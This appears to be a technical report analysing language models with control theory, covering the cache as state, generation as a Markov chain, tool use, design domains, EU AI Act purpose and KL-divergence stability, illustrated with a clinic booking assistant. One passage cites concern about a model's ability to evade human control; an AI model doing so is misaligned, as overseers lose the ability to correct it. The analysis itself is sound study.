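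The size of the state also depends on the design of the attention layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes variants in which several attention heads in a layer share the same keys and values, or in which the program stores one compressed vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. If all 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small shared one set of keys and values, each token would add only 1,536 numbers to the state.

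### When the context window is full

Pakniyat's proof assumes that tokens are only added. It no longer applies once the context window is full, because the program then also has to drop the oldest token.

If the toy window holds only three tokens, the second 9 pushes out the 4. Recalculating from 2, 9, 9 gives first-layer results of 2, 5.5 and 6.67. The stored results for the 2 and the first 9 were 3 and 5, because both included the 4. In a real transformer, the keys and values from the second layer upwards are computed from mixtures like these. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token, and dropping a token moves every remaining one forward a place, so even its first-layer keys and values change.

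The software can recalculate everything from the shortened text. The output is then exactly what the model would give for that text, but the program has to rebuild the cache at every step. (One could still call the cache a state if it identifies the tokens: recover the text from it, shorten the text and start again. That makes the cache a very expensive way of storing text.)

The software can also drop the oldest entries and keep the rest unchanged, if the model's position encoding allows it. In the toy, the second layer's result for the newest token is then 4.89, where recalculation gives 4.72. The results differ because the remaining entries still depend on the dropped 4. The cache is still a state, but of a different system, in which the tokens in the window no longer determine what comes next. With 12 layers and a window of 1,024, a dropped token can affect results up to 12 × 1,023 =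 12,276 tokens later.

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, mixes these two systems. In his equation for generation, the next token's probabilities depend only on the tokens in the window, but he also says that information from dropped tokens survives in the hidden states of the tokens that remain. That is true if the software keeps old entries, but not if it recalculates them from the current window, as the equation describes.

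The difference could matter to a patient who writes "I use a wheelchair" at the start of a very long conversation. If the assistant replied "I'll look for a step-free room" and that reply is still in the window, both systems keep the information. If every mention has dropped out of the window, a system that recalculates loses the information, while one that keeps old entries may retain some trace of it. An engineer therefore has to find out which method the vendor's software uses before choosing the state.

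### Whether the cache is the smallest state

Pakniyat calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic" but proves only that it is sufficient. In Kalman's linear theory, a state space is minimal if the inputs can reach every state in it and the outputs can distinguish any two states. The cache fails the first condition. As long as the window has not overflowed, the token string determines the cache, so only a tiny fraction of the possible lists of 18.9 million numbers can occur. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 15.6 bits to store, so a full window of text fits into about 2 kilobytes, while the cache, at two bytes a number, takes about 38 megabytes.

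Qasim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining the network's internal calculations. They show that each layer's keys and values can be computed by fixed calculations from the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its result. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the models they tested, the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token and one residual vector takes 5 kilobytes. They call the cache "entirely redundant", which is true only if something else stores the past. If only one vector is stored per token, the safe choice is the one entering the first layer, because the next token needs keys and values from every layer. In many models this vector is looked up in a table by the token's number in the vocabulary, so storing that number would be enough.

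Redundant entries are not the same as unimportant ones. Qasim and colleagues also tested five methods that save memory by permanently deleting part of the cache. The text then matched the original at only 5% to 28% of the tokens. (This is a harsh measure, since one different token can change all the later ones without making the text worse.)

Even the token string may not be a minimal state. If two strings led to the same probabilities for every possible continuation, they would count as one state. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bottlenecked Transformers* that training encourages the cache to preserve details of the history that later predictions don't need. They trained a second network to rewrite cache entries after each step of a mathematical argument, and accuracy rose by up to 6.6 percentage points on some tasks. That suggests a good summary can omit some details,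 but the rewriting also changes the model's output, so it doesn't yield a smaller exact state. A state for analysing the clinic's bookings can merge "half past four" and "16:30", since they mean the same appointment. An exact state has to distinguish them because the model's probabilities after the two phrases will almost certainly differ slightly.

### Text generation as a finite Markov chain

If the software recalculates from the tokens in the window, the token string is the natural state. At each step, the model draws a token, adds it to the string and drops the oldest token if the string is too long. The probabilities for the next string depend only on the current string, so the process is a Markov chain. It has finitely many states because the vocabulary and the window are both finite. Pakniyat proves this, as do Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Models as Markov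 Chains*. Sagawa calls the token sequence "genuinely non-Markovian", but he means the sequence of single tokens, where the latest token alone doesn't determine the probabilities for the next one.

Zekri and colleagues trained a small model whose chain they could write out in full. It had two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which allows 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 strings. They gave the model every string in turn and recorded its probabilities in a table of 14 rows and 14 columns. The training digits appear to have followed a parity rule, in which the next digit is 0 if the last three add up to an even number and 1 otherwise. (The paper prints 0 for both cases, presumably by mistake.)

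Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely token, which makes the chain deterministic. Under the parity rule, the window 001 leads to 011, then 110, then 100 and then 001 again, so the digits repeat 0011 forever. Pakniyat proves that every greedy run ends in a cycle. There are only finitely many strings, so a long enough run must return to one it has already visited and then repeat the same steps. The proof assumes that nobody adds new text and that the program breaks ties in a fixed way.

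The theorem is too weak to explain why greedy decoding gets stuck in repetition, though Pakniyat presents it as the reason. GPT-2 small has 50,257^1,024 possible full contexts, or about 10^4814, and under the theorem a run could visit nearly all of them before repeating. A loop that appears after a few hundred tokens must come from what the model has learned, such as a tendency to copy recent phrases.

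With random sampling, we can instead study how often each string occurs in the long run. A stationary distribution is a set of long-run frequencies that another step does not change. Every finite chain has at least one. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) studies simpler models that look back only a few tokens. It shows that such a model has exactly one stationary distribution if every context can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period.

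How fast a chain settles depends strongly on the temperature, a number by which the program divides the model's scores before turning them into probabilities. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens. In the experiment by Zekri and colleagues, the small model settled after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after 300 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps, presumably because it hardly ever jumped from one deterministic cycle to another.

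Zekri and colleagues also bound how far any such chain can be from its stationary distribution after n tokens. The distance is at most (1 − 2ε) raised to a power that increases by one with each full window of text, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another within one window. For GPT-2 small, the probabilities of getting from any context to each of the 10^4814 possible contexts must add up to 1, so ε is at most about 10^−4814. The bound therefore takes more than 10^4813 windows of text to fall below one half. The real chain may settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

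The theorem also assumes that every token always has a nonzero probability, but many programs set the probabilities of all but the most likely tokens to zero. Models also produce an end-of-text token, and *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that if generation stops there for good, no other state can be reached. A clinic reply that ends after 60 words then stays in that final state, and the stationary distribution contains no information about whether those 60 words were right.

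### What a state space of this size rules out

The transition table for GPT-2 small would have about 10^4819 non-zero entries, too many to write down. A computer checking a trillion contexts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^30 contexts. This rules out exhaustive testing and any method that stores a value for each state, such as a Lyapunov function stored as a table or a reachable set stored as a list. There is also far too little data to estimate every entry. For GPT-3, a larger successor, Zekri and colleagues compare about 10^9632 non-zero entries with 5 × 10^11 training tokens.

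An engineer can still use arguments based on the network's structure. Pakniyat's proof about the cache covers every context that fits in the window without listing any of them, just as the calculation for the spring covered every displacement. An engineer can also work with a summary, such as whether the assistant has offered a slot that is taken. That question has two answers, however many texts lead to each. But the summary may not be a state. If the chance of a double booking depends on something the summary leaves out, the summary's past is not enough to give the right probabilities for its future.

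### Layers, tokens and tool calls

Pakniyat uses three counters for a language model with tools. The first counts layers and runs from 1 to 12 each time GPT-2 small produces a token. The second counts tokens, and the third counts switches between writing text and running a tool, which happen at irregular times.

Much confusion comes from mixing up layers and tokens. Passing through the layers is a deterministic calculation that always ends after 12 steps, each with its own weights, whereas generating tokens is random and can go on indefinitely. Pakniyat criticises control papers for confusing the two. For example, some researchers prove that the vectors for different tokens draw closer together as a network gets deeper, but this doesn't establish that a conversation settles down as it gets longer.

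Pakniyat models tool use as a hybrid system, which in control theory means one that combines gradual or step-by-step changes with switches between modes. A complete tool request switches the agent from generation mode to tool mode, and the tool's result enters the context in a single jump that switches it back. When the clinic's assistant looks up free slots, it switches modes twice before writing its offer.

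The jump can also remove older tokens. If a calendar printout takes up 900 tokens of a 1,024-token window, only 124 older tokens can stay. Pakniyat's truncation rule removes the oldest tokens first, starting with the clinic's standing instructions, which come at the beginning. Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 tokens as a typical window for current models, which would take much longer to fill, but the rule would eventually remove the same instructions.

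For an agent, the context is no longer a complete state. Two runs can have exactly the same text when the assistant requests the calendar and still get different results, because in one of them the receptionist has just taken a phone booking. The state has to include the mode, the context, the notes and the calendar. Pakniyat's diagram does show an environment with a state of its own, but the paper leaves a detailed treatment of agents to later work. (Its bounds on accumulated errors also need a separate definition of a correct claim, since the chain describes only which texts occur.)

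### The prompt as an input or an initial condition

Pakniyat also criticises earlier work, mainly *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) by Bhargava and colleagues, for how it handles the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. That paper treats prompting as a control problem. According to Pakniyat, it introduces the prompt in one place as an input that continues the text and in another as part of the initial state.

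Pulling a mass on a spring out 10 centimetres and letting go sets the initial condition, while pushing it on its way back is an input. If the prompt sets the starting state and nobody intervenes afterwards, there are no inputs, so controllability doesn't apply and the only question is which starting states lead to the target.

Which description fits depends on the time step. If one step is one token, the patient's message is complete before the reply begins, so it belongs to the initial state. Pakniyat therefore calls the generation of a reply "uncontrolled". If one step is one message, the conversation so far is the state and the new message is an input. For single tokens, Krishnamurthy instead treats the cache as the state and each chosen token as an action that determines the next cache. This suits an engineer who wants to intervene in the choice of tokens, but if the system boundary includes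 the random choice of token, the token is not an input.

An engineer can use any of these descriptions, provided that one analysis sticks to one of them. The table gives four for the clinic.

| One step | State | Input | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | The numbers for every token at that depth | None after the first layer | How much can a small change in the text grow inside the network? |
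| One token | The token string, or the cache, depending on the software | None, or the chosen token | Does a reply start repeating itself? |
| One event, such as a message, a booking or a calendar refresh | Conversation, notes, calendar, and the calendar tool's copy | Patients' messages, phone bookings, the date and time | Can a patient lose a confirmed appointment without hearing about it? |
| One session | Notes and calendar | All the messages in the session | Does a bad line in the notes make later sessions worse? |

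The clinic's claim about lost appointments needs the third row. The inputs have to include the date, because "next Thursday" refers to a different day each week. The state has to include the calendar and the tool's copy of it as separate parts, because the two can differ. On the day of the double booking, the calendar showed 4:30 as taken and the copy showed it as free. If the state contained only the calendar, it would be the same whether the tool had refreshed its copy a minute ago or the night before, but the assistant would offer the slot only in the second case.

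## Stating required behaviour when the scope is open-ended

A thermostat's required behaviour can be stated in one line: keep the room at 20 degrees. A thermometer measures the same quantity that the set point specifies, so the difference between the two gives, at any moment, the size of the error and whether the room needs more or less heat. An engineer can also require the room to be back within half a degree of the set point half an hour after somebody closes the window, and can test whether it is.

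Driving well means different things on a motorway and outside a school, so no single number is enough to specify how a self-driving car should behave. Engineers therefore also list the conditions in which the car should be able to drive, called its operational design domain. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reproduces, covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A simple domain might be "motorways, in dry weather, by daylight".

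Even for cars, such a list is never complete, because nobody can enumerate every driving situation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) says design domains necessarily approximate real conditions. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, no existing vocabulary for describing these domains guarantees completeness, and a very detailed description can become intractable. The guide suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where it turns out to affect the vehicle. This works reasonably well because rain, light and speed are physical quantities that the car can measure to check whether it is still inside its domain.

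For the clinic's assistant, most of the conditions that matter are in what patients write. Even a natural-seeming domain such as "messages about appointments" has an unclear boundary. "I've had chest pain since Tuesday, can I come in before Thursday?" is about an appointment, but it may also be an emergency. No sensor can determine whether that message falls inside the domain. Deciding that takes about as much understanding of language as answering the message does.

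### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act relies heavily on a system's intended purpose, roughly the use the provider specifies for it, including its context and conditions. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), which discusses the draft Act, explains that many AI systems have a fixed purpose, which regulators can use to classify them as low or high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays and one that sorts holiday photographs may be similar as software, but their mistakes have very different consequences.

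Purpose also matters after a high-risk system goes into use. Under a passage of the Act that Ullrich and colleagues quote, the person overseeing such a system should be able to stop it "if it does not perform as intended". Applying that test requires a record of what the provider intended.

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* states that general-purpose systems "lack a particular intended purpose", and users can adapt them to an indeterminate number of objectives. For the underlying models, the final Act relies on capability instead. Under the text reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model can count as general-purpose regardless of how its provider markets it. The Act presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Having these capabilities is one of the grounds for classifying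 a model as a systemic risk. Regulators can check whether a model exceeds this threshold, but the threshold doesn't specify any required behaviour for an engineer to test.

A general-purpose model can gain a specific purpose when somebody builds it into a product. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) notes that a system based on such a model counts as an ordinary AI system under the Act if it serves specific objectives, but finds the legal status of systems that remain general less clear. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) treats the use of general-purpose models in high-risk systems as a separate compliance question, and expects that fitting the models to specific tasks will require close cooperation with the firms that build them into products.

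The firm that built the clinic's assistant can state the purpose as "booking, moving and cancelling appointments", even if the vendor that trained the model never considered clinics. An engineer still has to turn that purpose into requirements, because it doesn't specify which bookings would be wrong or how the assistant should respond to the chest pain.

### Design domains for language models

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending operational design domains from cars to general-purpose models. Khlaaf argues that these models have too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate their risks without such a domain. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general. Khlaaf similarly wants one risk assessment for each intended use of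 a model.

The proposed domain has five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data and staff. Assessors work through combinations of these and record the hazards they find. In one sample entry, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier under-represent some groups of patients. The application is health, the relevant part of the system is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the potential effect is more missed cancers.

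Khlaaf also distinguishes between system requirements, which express what people want from a system, and safety requirements, which limit the harm it may do in the process. For example, a car should get into the correct lane before a turn. But it should not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The clinic might want cancelled slots filled quickly, but not by moving other patients' appointments without asking them.

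This helps find hazards, but it isn't yet a design domain like those for cars. The five headings cover who might be harmed and how, but they don't include a rule for deciding whether a particular message is inside the domain. Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of each hazard out of scope, and illustrates the method with three sample hazards without testing whether it finds more hazards than other methods.

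A narrow enough task does allow such a rule. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a language model that reads a short text and works out how many times somebody has flipped a coin. Its design domain is texts with at most two flips, so anybody can check whether a text belongs. The clinic could similarly restrict the assistant to messages that request one change to one appointment, but this would exclude many real messages.

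*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, makes a certified design domain one of three layers of protection. The domain covers what an agent is allowed to do as well as what it is able to do. For example, a robot may be able to get through a crowded hospital corridor at hours when the hospital's rules forbid it. Leaving the domain invalidates the guarantees that depend on it and triggers a fallback, such as a restricted plan or a human takeover. The paper leaves open how to keep the guarantees when conditions drift from those under which the domain was certified.

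There are good reasons to doubt that the idea will transfer easily. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) considers the concept poorly defined even for narrower systems, because some people use it for the conditions they ideally expect and others for the conditions they can specify. It adds that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't specify the domain well. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, warn that general-purpose AI can exceed the context-specific limits of established assurance methods.

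McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point to concerns that lie beyond any particular context of use, such as a model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make bombs. A design domain written for one clinic does not address these concerns. For the clinic's own risks, though, Khlaaf's central point seems right that a claim that the assistant is safe means little unless it names a use. It is hard to check, message by message, whether the assistant is still being used in the way that was assessed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI developers for replacing established safety terms with "ill-defined alternatives", and a design domain that nobody can check would have the same fault.

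### Requiring the same behaviour in different circumstances

Ullrich and colleagues start from particular influences on a system instead of from its whole domain. Some influences should make no difference to the output, and for these they define circumstance robustness. The developer lists the factors and gives each a range. The system is robust if, for any two circumstances within those ranges,

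P(Y|X) in circumstance 1 = P(Y|X) in circumstance 2

For instance, an object detector should give the same probabilities under any sensor noise within the stated range. The definition requires developers to write down assumptions they might otherwise leave unstated, such as the manufacturing tolerances of a camera.

For the assistant, let X be the patient's request, and let the list contain two factors, spelling mistakes (up to one in every ten words) and whether there is a greeting. Each possible reply to a request for a slot after four next week should then have the same probability in every version of the request.

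A trained network will almost never satisfy this definition exactly. If the assistant offers Thursday with probability 0.900 when the patient spells everything correctly and 0.899 when she makes a mistake, it has failed. A practical version needs a tolerance, and therefore a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

Deciding what to put on the list is a deeper problem. For a camera, the data sheet helps identify which disturbances to include. For free text, deciding that a difference is irrelevant requires knowing what the assistant should do with the message. "I use a wheelchair" should change which room a booking assistant offers, but "I'm a vegetarian" shouldn't. For a hospital's catering assistant, only the second should change what it offers. Anyone who could write the full list for a general-purpose assistant would already have specified its scope. Ullrich and colleagues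 leave it to later work to define how well a system generalises across its intended design domain.

A robust system can also be consistently wrong. For example, an assistant that wrongly told every patient the clinic had closed down would count as robust. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that a robust system's performance remains as specified, but this follows only if the performance was acceptable in one of the circumstances and the right answer is the same in all of them.

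### KL divergence and the required amount of change

The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible output, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under P and its probability under Q, then averages these logarithms using the probabilities from P:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outputs y of P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y))

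Suppose the assistant offers Thursday or Friday with probability 0.5 each in circumstance P, and with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in circumstance Q. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With P and Q swapped it is about 0.37, so unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order. The divergence is zero only if the probabilities are identical, and infinite if an output that is possible in P has zero probability in Q.

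An engineer could repair the definition of robustness by requiring, say, a KL divergence of at most 0.01. The change from 0.900 to 0.899 would then pass, because its divergence is only about 0.000006. But KL divergence depends only on the outputs' probabilities, not on their meaning. If spelling mistakes raised the chance of cancelling the wrong patient's appointment from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the divergence would be about 0.0014. The tolerance would allow this tenfold increase but rule out the harmless shift between Thursday and Friday.

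Ullrich and colleagues use KL divergence in their second definition, circumstance sensitivity, which covers influences that should change the output. One of their examples is a child on the pavement, where even a slight change in the child's behaviour may call for a different decision by the car. For each factor, the developer sets a threshold, a ratio and a tolerance. Whenever two values of the factor differ by an amount d greater than the threshold, the definition requires

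(ratio − tolerance) × d/threshold < KL divergence < (ratio + tolerance) × d/threshold

Twice the change in circumstance should therefore produce about twice the divergence.

This band can reject a perfectly regular system, as the following worked example, which is not from Ullrich and colleagues, shows. Suppose the output is a number drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1 and a mean equal to the circumstance. When the circumstance changes by d, the curve shifts by d, and the KL divergence between the old and new curves is d²/2. Let the threshold be 1, the ratio 0.5 and the tolerance 0.1.

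| Change in circumstance | KL divergence | Permitted band | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.605 | 0.44 to 0.66 | Passes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Fails |

With these settings, every change of 1.2 or more fails, although the system responds in the same way throughout, because the divergence grows with the square of the change while the band grows in proportion to it. The same mismatch arises whenever the probabilities vary smoothly with the circumstance, at least for small changes. In this example, an engineer could fix it by comparing the square root of the divergence with the band and raising the ratio to 0.7. The square root is about 0.71 × d, which would fall within the new band of 0.6 × d to 0.8 × d.

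These changes would not fix the definition's other weaknesses. The divergence would be the same whether the mean rose or fell by 2 when the circumstance rose by 2, so a car that speeds up as a child steps towards the road could pass the same test as one that slows down. The definition also covers every pair of circumstances in both orders, and the two orders can give different results. If the circumstances behind the Thursday and Friday offers were 1.1 apart, the original band of 0.44 to 0.66 would accept the divergence of 0.51 and reject the one of 0.37. Many circumstances also have no numerical size, so nobody can put a number on the difference between "I use a wheelchair" and "I use a walking frame".

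Ullrich and colleagues also define stability by KL divergence, so their definition has the same limitation of not capturing the direction or consequences of a change. It is usually clearer to specify a response by naming the quantity that should change and by how much. For example, the car's speed should fall, or every offer to a patient who uses a wheelchair should be for a step-free room.

### Measuring error in the task

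Pakniyat makes a related point about measuring errors by the distance between states. As noted earlier, one changed digit in a date can send a patient to the clinic on the wrong day. Conversely, "See you at half past four on Thursday" has few words in common with "Your appointment is on Thursday at 4:30" but is just as correct. Measuring distance between the numbers inside the network doesn't solve this problem, because they represent the text, not the calendar.

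Pakniyat therefore adds an evaluator to the model of text generation. It applies only when the text contains a complete, checkable claim. A readout map, which is a function from the model's raw output to the quantity being judged, extracts the claim's content. The error is the distance between that content and a reference value. In the clinic, a claim might be "4:30 on Thursday is free", and the reference value comes from the calendar. The error is 0 if the slot is free and 1 if it isn't. The error is undefined for a half-finished sentence and infinite for a malformed claim.

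The sequence of errors then has a simple bound. Assume that after every history in which all claims so far were correct, the next claim is wrong with probability at least a. The probability that the first claim is correct is then at most 1 − a, the probability that the first two are both correct is at most (1 − a)², and so on:

probability that the first M claims are all correct ≤ (1 − a)^M

With a = 0.01 and M = 100, this gives about 37%, so even a low error rate makes an error likely over a long task.

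The bound depends on its assumption holding "after every history", so an average error rate of 1% is not enough. Suppose the calendar tool has a stale copy in 1 conversation out of 100, and every claim in that conversation is wrong while all claims in the other 99 are right. The average error rate is 1%, but the chance of 100 correct claims in a row is 99%. The assumption fails here because, after one correct claim, the chance of a later error is zero. A clinic that put its measured 1% error rate into the formula would get the wrong answer. Pakniyat leaves estimating a for real models and tasks to later work.

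A history with a fault can also end well. The assistant may write that 4:30 is free, read the calendar again and correct itself before booking 4:45. That run contains a fault, but the patient gets a proper appointment. Pakniyat states that the bound covers fault-free histories and not the correctness of the final result. Whether the history or the final result matters depends on what a false claim causes before it is corrected. If each claim triggers a text message to another patient, a later correction comes too late to stop the message.

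Pakniyat's other result covers the size of errors. If the expected error rises by at least a fixed amount with each claim, whatever has happened so far, it accumulates at that rate or faster. This assumption doesn't suit the clinic's evaluator, because an error of 1 can't rise any further. Even with a fixed amount of zero, the assumption would mean that an assistant never makes a right claim after a wrong one.

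Both results can show that a system is unreliable, but a clinic wants evidence that it is reliable. The same argument can also give a lower bound on reliability. If the chance of an error on the next claim is never more than b after a fault-free history, at least (1 − b)^M of runs get through M claims without a fault. If b is 1 in 10,000, at least 99% of runs get through 100 claims without a fault. However, the clinic would have to establish that limit for every history that can arise, and tests only sample some. It would also need a reference value for every claim. The calendar provides one for free slots, but nothing comparable exists for a reassuring reply to a worried patient.

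### Choosing what to specify

The clinic can make the problem smaller by narrowing the assistant's scope. The cheapest way is an instruction to discuss only appointments. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models given a specific purpose accept the right requests and refuse the rest, and found every model far from reliable. Additional prompts that pointed the model back to its instructions or to the user's question improved refusals substantially. (These were models available in September 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

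*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) gives a mathematical guarantee instead. A general language model proposes a reply to the user. A small guide model, trained only on texts from the permitted domain, then computes the reply's probability without seeing the prompt. The program discards the reply if the general model's probability exceeds the guide's by more than a set factor per token. So for any prompt, the probability of sending a particular reply on one attempt is at most the guide's probability for that reply, multiplied by the factor once for each token.

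In an illustration by Emde and colleagues, the general model gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to tokens in a permitted reply and 0.01 to tokens in an off-topic one. The general model's probabilities are 2 and 10 times the guide's, so allowing a factor of up to 4 per token lets the permitted reply through and blocks the off-topic one. If the off-topic reply has 20 tokens, the probability of producing it is at most (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−28.

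The filter also discards good replies. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on a set of medical questions. When Emde and colleagues tightened the filter until no off-topic reply in their sample could have a probability above 1 in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7%. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, it fell to 47.7%.

They had to use a sample because nobody can list all the off-topic replies, and the limit applies to each reply separately. They suggest that a service with 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year, could set the limit at about 10^−9 if it can tolerate one reply from the sample a year. That is right for any single reply, but if the sample contained 1,000 replies, the limits would add up and allow about 300 such replies a year.

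The guide also can't account for context. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible answer to a question about tax reports but a terrible one to a question about how often to shower. At the clinic, "Yes, that's fine" is a good reply to a patient who wants to bring her daughter, but not to one who wants to take a double dose of her tablets before she comes.

Patients will still write about other things when the assistant's scope is narrow, so someone has to specify how those messages are handled. If the receptionist handles them, the clinic needs another arrangement for when the receptionist is off duty, such as at nine in the evening.

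The clinic could instead specify behaviour task by task, as in Khlaaf's proposal of one assessment per use. Booking, moving and cancelling an appointment would each get a design domain, an evaluator and a target error rate. This gives the clearest tests, but people have to write and maintain a specification for every task, and each message has to be matched to a task. Tasks also interact. If a patient asks to move her appointment and the assistant handles this as a cancellation followed by a booking, it can cancel correctly, report correctly that nothing else is free, and leave her with no appointment.

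A specification can forbid certain outcomes, which avoids having to list tasks or messages. One example is the clinic's claim that no patient loses a confirmed appointment without hearing about it first. The claim applies to every message, including ones that nobody foresaw, and ordinary software can enforce much of it. The calendar program can reject a second booking for the same slot and hold a slot until the message service has confirmed that the patient received the notice.

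But an assistant that never books anything also satisfies this requirement, so the clinic would still need some measure of usefulness. The list of forbidden outcomes also includes only those its writers foresaw. Rules about the calendar, for example, would not stop the assistant from telling the patient with chest pain that the first free slot is on Thursday.

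## Defining and testing stability

A specification covers what the assistant should do, but the clinic also needs to know how the assistant behaves after an error. If a false statement gets into a patient's notes, the assistant might correct it in the next session or build on it for months. Control engineers treat this as a question of stability. People who work on AI also use "stability" for at least two other properties, and showing that a system has one of these properties does little to show that it has the others.

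### Three meanings of stability

The standard definition of stability in control theory comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An equilibrium is stable if, for any tolerance, however small, every run that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays within that tolerance of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if those runs also converge to it. A pendulum without friction is stable when it hangs straight down, because a small push causes only a small swing. Friction makes it asymptotically stable, because the swings then die out.

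In a second sense, a predictor is stable if it keeps working when the data in use differ from the training data, for instance because a hospital has bought a new scanner. Ullrich and colleagues trace this usage to research on causality and argue that this kind of stability is not enough for AI systems with memory.

The third meaning, from learning theory, applies to the training procedure, which is algorithmically stable if replacing one training example barely changes the model it produces. Theorists value this because the resulting model performs about as well on new data from the same source as on its training data.

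A small classifier can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, using only the number of days between booking and appointment. It has records of 500 patients who came and 500 who didn't, with waits of up to 60 days. The training procedure averages the wait in each group, gets 12 days for those who came and 28 for those who didn't, and sets a threshold halfway between them, at 20 days. The classifier predicts that anyone with a longer wait will miss the appointment.

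Replacing one record with another from the same group moves that group's average by at most 60/500 = 0.12 days and the threshold by at most 0.06 days, so the procedure is algorithmically stable. But if the clinic starts sending reminders to everybody who waits more than 20 days, and most of them now come, the classifier will be wrong about most of them, so it isn't stable under that shift in the data. Lyapunov's definition doesn't apply because the classifier has no state. Each prediction depends only on one patient's wait, so no earlier disturbance can grow or die out.

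That changes if the clinic recalculates the threshold every month and sends reminders to the patients above it. The threshold then determines who gets a reminder, which affects the next month's records and therefore the next threshold. Suppose the threshold would stay at 20 if nothing disturbed it, and each month's deviation from 20 is −0.5 times the last. A threshold of 22 is then followed by 19 and 20.5, and the loop is stable. If the factor is −1.5, the thresholds are 22, 17, 24.5 and 13.25, and the deviations keep growing. The training procedure is algorithmically stable in both cases, because changing one record still has almost no effect on the threshold, but the reminders change many records at once.

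### A stability condition based on KL divergence

Ullrich and colleagues propose a stability condition for AI systems with a memory. It uses the KL divergence between the system's output probabilities at successive times:

D(t) = KL(P(Y|X) at time t ‖ P(Y|X) at time t−1)

Under this definition, the system is stable if D(t+1) never exceeds D(t), except when the circumstances change. One example is a program in a car that predicts how other road users will move. If something blocks the car's view of a road user, the predictions may change abruptly, but the changes should then die down.

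They model this on Lyapunov's method and conclude that KL divergence can serve as a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function is a non-negative function of the state that is zero only at the equilibrium, and whose decrease along every path proves stability. For the mass on its spring, one such function is

V = |2 × position + velocity| + |position + velocity|

The two terms of V correspond to the two parts of the motion described earlier, so each step reduces the first to 90% of its size and the second to 80%. After a release at 10 centimetres, V is 30, then 26, then 22.6. V is zero only if position and velocity are both zero, and it decreases at each step from any other state, so every disturbance dies out.

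A Lyapunov function must be positive away from the equilibrium to show stability. D(t) fails this condition because it is zero whenever the output probabilities stay the same for one step, even if the system is not at the equilibrium. Ullrich and colleagues require only that a Lyapunov function be zero at the equilibrium and nowhere negative. A function that is zero everywhere meets that requirement and never increases, even for a pendulum balanced upright, which is unstable.

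A counterexample, which is this report's own and not from Ullrich and colleagues, shows how the condition fails. Suppose a program estimates how many minutes a check-up takes, and its output follows a normal distribution with variance 1. If the mean rises by a fixed amount c each day, the KL divergence between one day and the next is always c²/2, so it never grows and the program meets the condition. With c = 0.1, the divergence is only 0.005, but after 1,000 days the mean has risen by 100 minutes, and it keeps rising without limit.

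Requiring the divergence to fall to zero would not solve this. In the second counterexample, the mean rises by 1/t minutes on day t, so the divergence, 1/(2t²), falls to zero. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and so does the estimate. It has risen by about 7.5 minutes after 1,000 days and 14.4 after a million.

A stable system can also fail the condition. If a sensor measures the position of the mass with normally distributed noise of variance 1, the divergence is half the square of the change in position. Over the first three steps after the release from 10 centimetres, the divergences are 0, 0.02 and about 0.06. They keep growing for more than half a second, even though the mass is returning to rest.

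Endless drift is impossible if the square roots of the divergences have a finite sum. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence, so the output probabilities must converge. A finite sum of the divergences themselves is not enough, since the second counterexample drifts endlessly even though its divergences add up to only about 0.82. The square roots have a finite sum if each divergence is smaller than the last by at least some fixed percentage.

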